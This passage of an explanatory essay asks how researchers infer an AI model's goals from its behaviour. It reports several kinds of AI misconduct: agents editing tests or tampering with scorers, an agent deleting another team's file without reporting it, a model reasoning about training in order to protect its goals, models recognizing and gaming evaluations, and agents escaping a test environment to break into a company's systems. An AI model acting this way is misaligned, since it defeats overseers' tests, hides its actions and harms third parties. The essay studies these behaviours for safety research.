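where n is the number of options and P_β is the formula at the start of this section. For an agent that makes several choices, the terms are added up. Because the score uses the best value of β, an agent does not need to be highly skilled to count as goal-directed, and measuring the reward in different units makes no difference.

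A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-logarithm units the researchers use. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 1 bit (0.69), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any agent measured against a goal that its actions cannot affect.

The score cannot distinguish between goals that predict the same choices. If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, both "go to the cheese" and "go left" score 1 bit. If the cheese is then on each side half the time and the mouse still always goes left, "go left" keeps its score and "go to the cheese" drops to 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.28 bits for "go to the cheese", because the score measures only whether the outcome is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues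 note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When the goal is unknown, researchers search a class of goals for the one with the highest score. They have to limit the class, because some reward will fit any given set of choices. One way is to let the reward depend only on a chosen outcome, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older than the score, looks for the reward that best explains an agent's behavior. In the version closest to the work of MacDermott and colleagues, the researcher lists some features of the outcome, and the method finds a weight for each one. The reward is the weighted sum of these features.

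In CoinRun, the features might be touching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In the training levels, the agent always does both or neither, so only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 6 fit the data equally well. If the method returns one of these pairs, the choice comes from the method, not the data.

Applied to a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the choice. There are far too many possible responses to list, but the model's earlier checkpoints can help. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. If training finds the best possible balance, the rewards for two responses y and z to the same prompt satisfy

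r(y) − r(z) = c · [ln(P_after(y)/P_before(y)) − ln(P_after(z)/P_before(z))],

where c is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that before training, a coding model repairs a bug in 20 percent of its responses and edits the test that detects the bug in 1 percent. After training, the figures are 40 and 10 percent. Repairs have become twice as common and edited tests ten times as common, so the implied reward for editing the test is higher than for repairing the bug by c · ln 5, or about 1.6c. A researcher who looked only at the final model would see four repairs for every edited test and might conclude that training favored repairs.

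This calculation assumes that training reached its optimum, which is rarely true of a large model. It also compares only responses to the same prompt. Its most important limitation is that it recovers the reward that shaped the responses, which may differ from the goal the model learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, was trained on one reward but learned to pursue something else.

Researchers could use these methods to score the same list of goals at every checkpoint, but few studies do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) comes close. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. However, a trait is a kind of behavior, and several goals can produce the same behavior. For example, a model might edit tests more often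 as training proceeds because it increasingly prefers passing them, or because it is increasingly confused about which files it is allowed to change.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers cannot easily check an inferred goal, because nobody knows a model's true objective. One solution is for one group to train a model to pursue a chosen goal, and for other people, who are not told the goal, to try to discover it. Marks and colleagues audited a language model this way in 2025.

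Such an audit is a recovery test for goals. If the auditors fail, their methods would probably also miss a similar goal that arose by accident. A success is harder to interpret because the auditors know there is something to find, and a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that developed unnoticed. The result can also depend on whether the auditors have access to the training data and the model's internals or only to its responses.

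### Doing the task, satisfying the checker or protecting a goal

A language model acting as an agent might aim to do the task, to satisfy whatever checks the task, or to protect its goals from being changed by training. These three broad candidates predict the same behavior on an ordinary task, because good work also passes the check and doesn't lead training to change the model. The table shows where their predictions could differ.

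| Situation | Does the task | Satisfies the checker | Protects its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut exists | Does the work | Does the work | Does the work |
| A shortcut would pass the check | Does the work | Takes the shortcut | Depends on what it expects training to reinforce |
| The model learns that the run will not affect training | No change | No change if the check still counts | May change |

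Tests of cheating mostly concern the second row. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on human reviewers or other language models, both of which can misjudge an agent's behavior.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

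| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to separate some candidates. A model that always took the easiest route past the checker would cheat in most scenarios that offer a shortcut, so this candidate describes GPT-6.2 Astra badly and Gemini 3.8 Flash much better. But an average can hide how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 8 percent if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8 percent of the runs of every scenario. The first pattern would suggest that something about those two scenarios matters, such as an unclear rule, while the second would look more like an occasional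 lapse.

"Cheating" also covers several kinds of behavior. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Tampering with a scorer is good evidence for "satisfies the checker". Deleting the file fits that candidate, but it also fits an agent that does its assigned task and ignores the effects on others.

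A cheating rate is weak evidence about the third candidate, because a model protecting its goals might behave perfectly in every scenario if it predicted that cheating would lead to retraining. A rate of 0.8 percent is therefore compatible both with a model that does the task and with one that does the task to protect some other goal.

### Confusion about the rules

Some apparent cheating may come from misunderstanding, which again makes it hard to separate a model's goals from its competence. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks and then asked them about any prohibited or suspicious actions. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, which the institute says may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

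The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from these tests, based on 475 runs per model. Among the models it lists first, the rates range from 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The institute counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it either goes outside the task's scope or is explicitly banned by the rules. Breaking an explicit ban is better evidence of a willingness to cheat than going beyond a scope the model had to infer.

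*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether clearer instructions stop cheating, using 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent across three prompts of increasing strictness. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the prompt increased cheating in four models. The cheating that remained is hard to attribute to unclear rules. The fall in the rate does not show that the other cheating came from misunderstanding, because the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. That warning would also have given a model whose only goal was to satisfy the checker a reason to stop.

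### Reasoning about training

In October 2026, the safety organization Apollo Research published evidence that bears more directly on the third candidate. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models while it was taking standard tests. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and so become more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests in which it appeared did not mention training or future models.

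Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Neither "does the task" nor the simplest version of "satisfies the checker" predicts it, since both concern only the current task. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it seemed to believe its developers wanted. The researchers worry that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them, by behaving well for as long as it expects training to change it.

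The transcripts show that the model can reason this way, but not that protecting its goals generally drives its behavior. The researchers' best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, so it may be an elaborate form of the second candidate. A stronger test would compare the model's actions on matched tasks that differ only in whether the run could affect training. If its reasoning mentions training but its actions do not change, the reasoning may have little effect on what it does.

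GLM-5.3 also shows that a model need not fit one candidate all the time. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions to reach correct answers in separate tests by the company Irregular. A list of goals could therefore be treated like the mixtures in the Markov-chain task, with weights that vary by situation.

Højmark and Newman argue that researchers should study such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, because it could do the most harm during training. OpenAI has the access to do this with its own models. It reports that similar reasoning sometimes appeared in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the effect on training but went ahead anyway.

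### When a model recognizes a test

Comparing a model's behavior with candidate goals works only if the model makes the same choices in the test as it would elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.

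Even if the effect is real, it has more than one possible explanation. The model may behave better when it believes someone is measuring its conduct. The added line may also have indicated that the user did not want the shortcut. A researcher could test the second explanation by stating in the prompt that shortcuts are unwelcome, without mentioning a benchmark.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but on the benchmark that peralice helped to develop, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often (roughly 30 percent against 10). The rates alone do not show whether the tests' results differ because of the scenarios, the definition of cheating or how easily Fable 5.2 recognizes each test.

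The problem extends beyond a few companies. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and therefore obey. In some scenarios, OpenAI's models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards by the end of training that researchers found it difficult to say whether a model believed it was being tested, and they could not simply set aside the runs in which it did.

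### Goals that change with the context

The instructions that a developer places before a conversation can change a language model's goal, so a single fixed candidate goal may not describe the model in every context. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the goals stated in these instructions significantly influenced how often GPT-5 behaved deceptively. A candidate for such a model has to take the instructions as part of its input, just as a predictor for the urn task takes the balls already drawn.

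This matters when people draw conclusions about important tasks from unimportant ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its title in connection with Gray Swan's results. That inference is sound if the same objective governs both kinds of task, and some evidence supports this. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misconduct. It also mentions that in July, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a security test.

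A low rate on unimportant tasks supports a weaker conclusion, because high stakes may change what a model has to gain, and every scenario in the test may lack them. Assuming that the rate would stay low when the stakes are high is like assuming that a CoinRun agent will find the coin anywhere because it found it in thousands of levels with the coin at the end.

### Ruling out a particular goal

An unlisted goal may fit the model's choices as well as the best listed one. This is a serious objection to naming a model's objective but a much weaker one to ruling a goal out, because a goal's predictions can fail whatever the true goal is. For example, the permeable wall ruled out "stay at the wall" as a description of the CoinRun agent's moves, without proving that the agent was trying to move right rather than following another rule with the same effect.

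For safety, ruling out a few dangerous goals may matter most. Suppose a model with one such goal would misbehave in at least 10 percent of a certain kind of run. If the model being tested behaves well in 100 independent runs of that kind, the probability of this result would be at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, if it had that goal. The researcher can then reject that goal without knowing the model's actual one.

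The rejection applies only to the goal combined with the assumed competence. A model that has the dangerous goal but lacks the skill to act on it would also pass the 100 runs, and might fail after further training. If a goal would lead to misconduct only in situations outside the test, the probability of 100 clean runs is 1, so they are no evidence against that goal. Gray Swan's rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is strong evidence against the goal of passing every check by the easiest route, unless the model recognized the scenarios as tests and behaved differently as a result.
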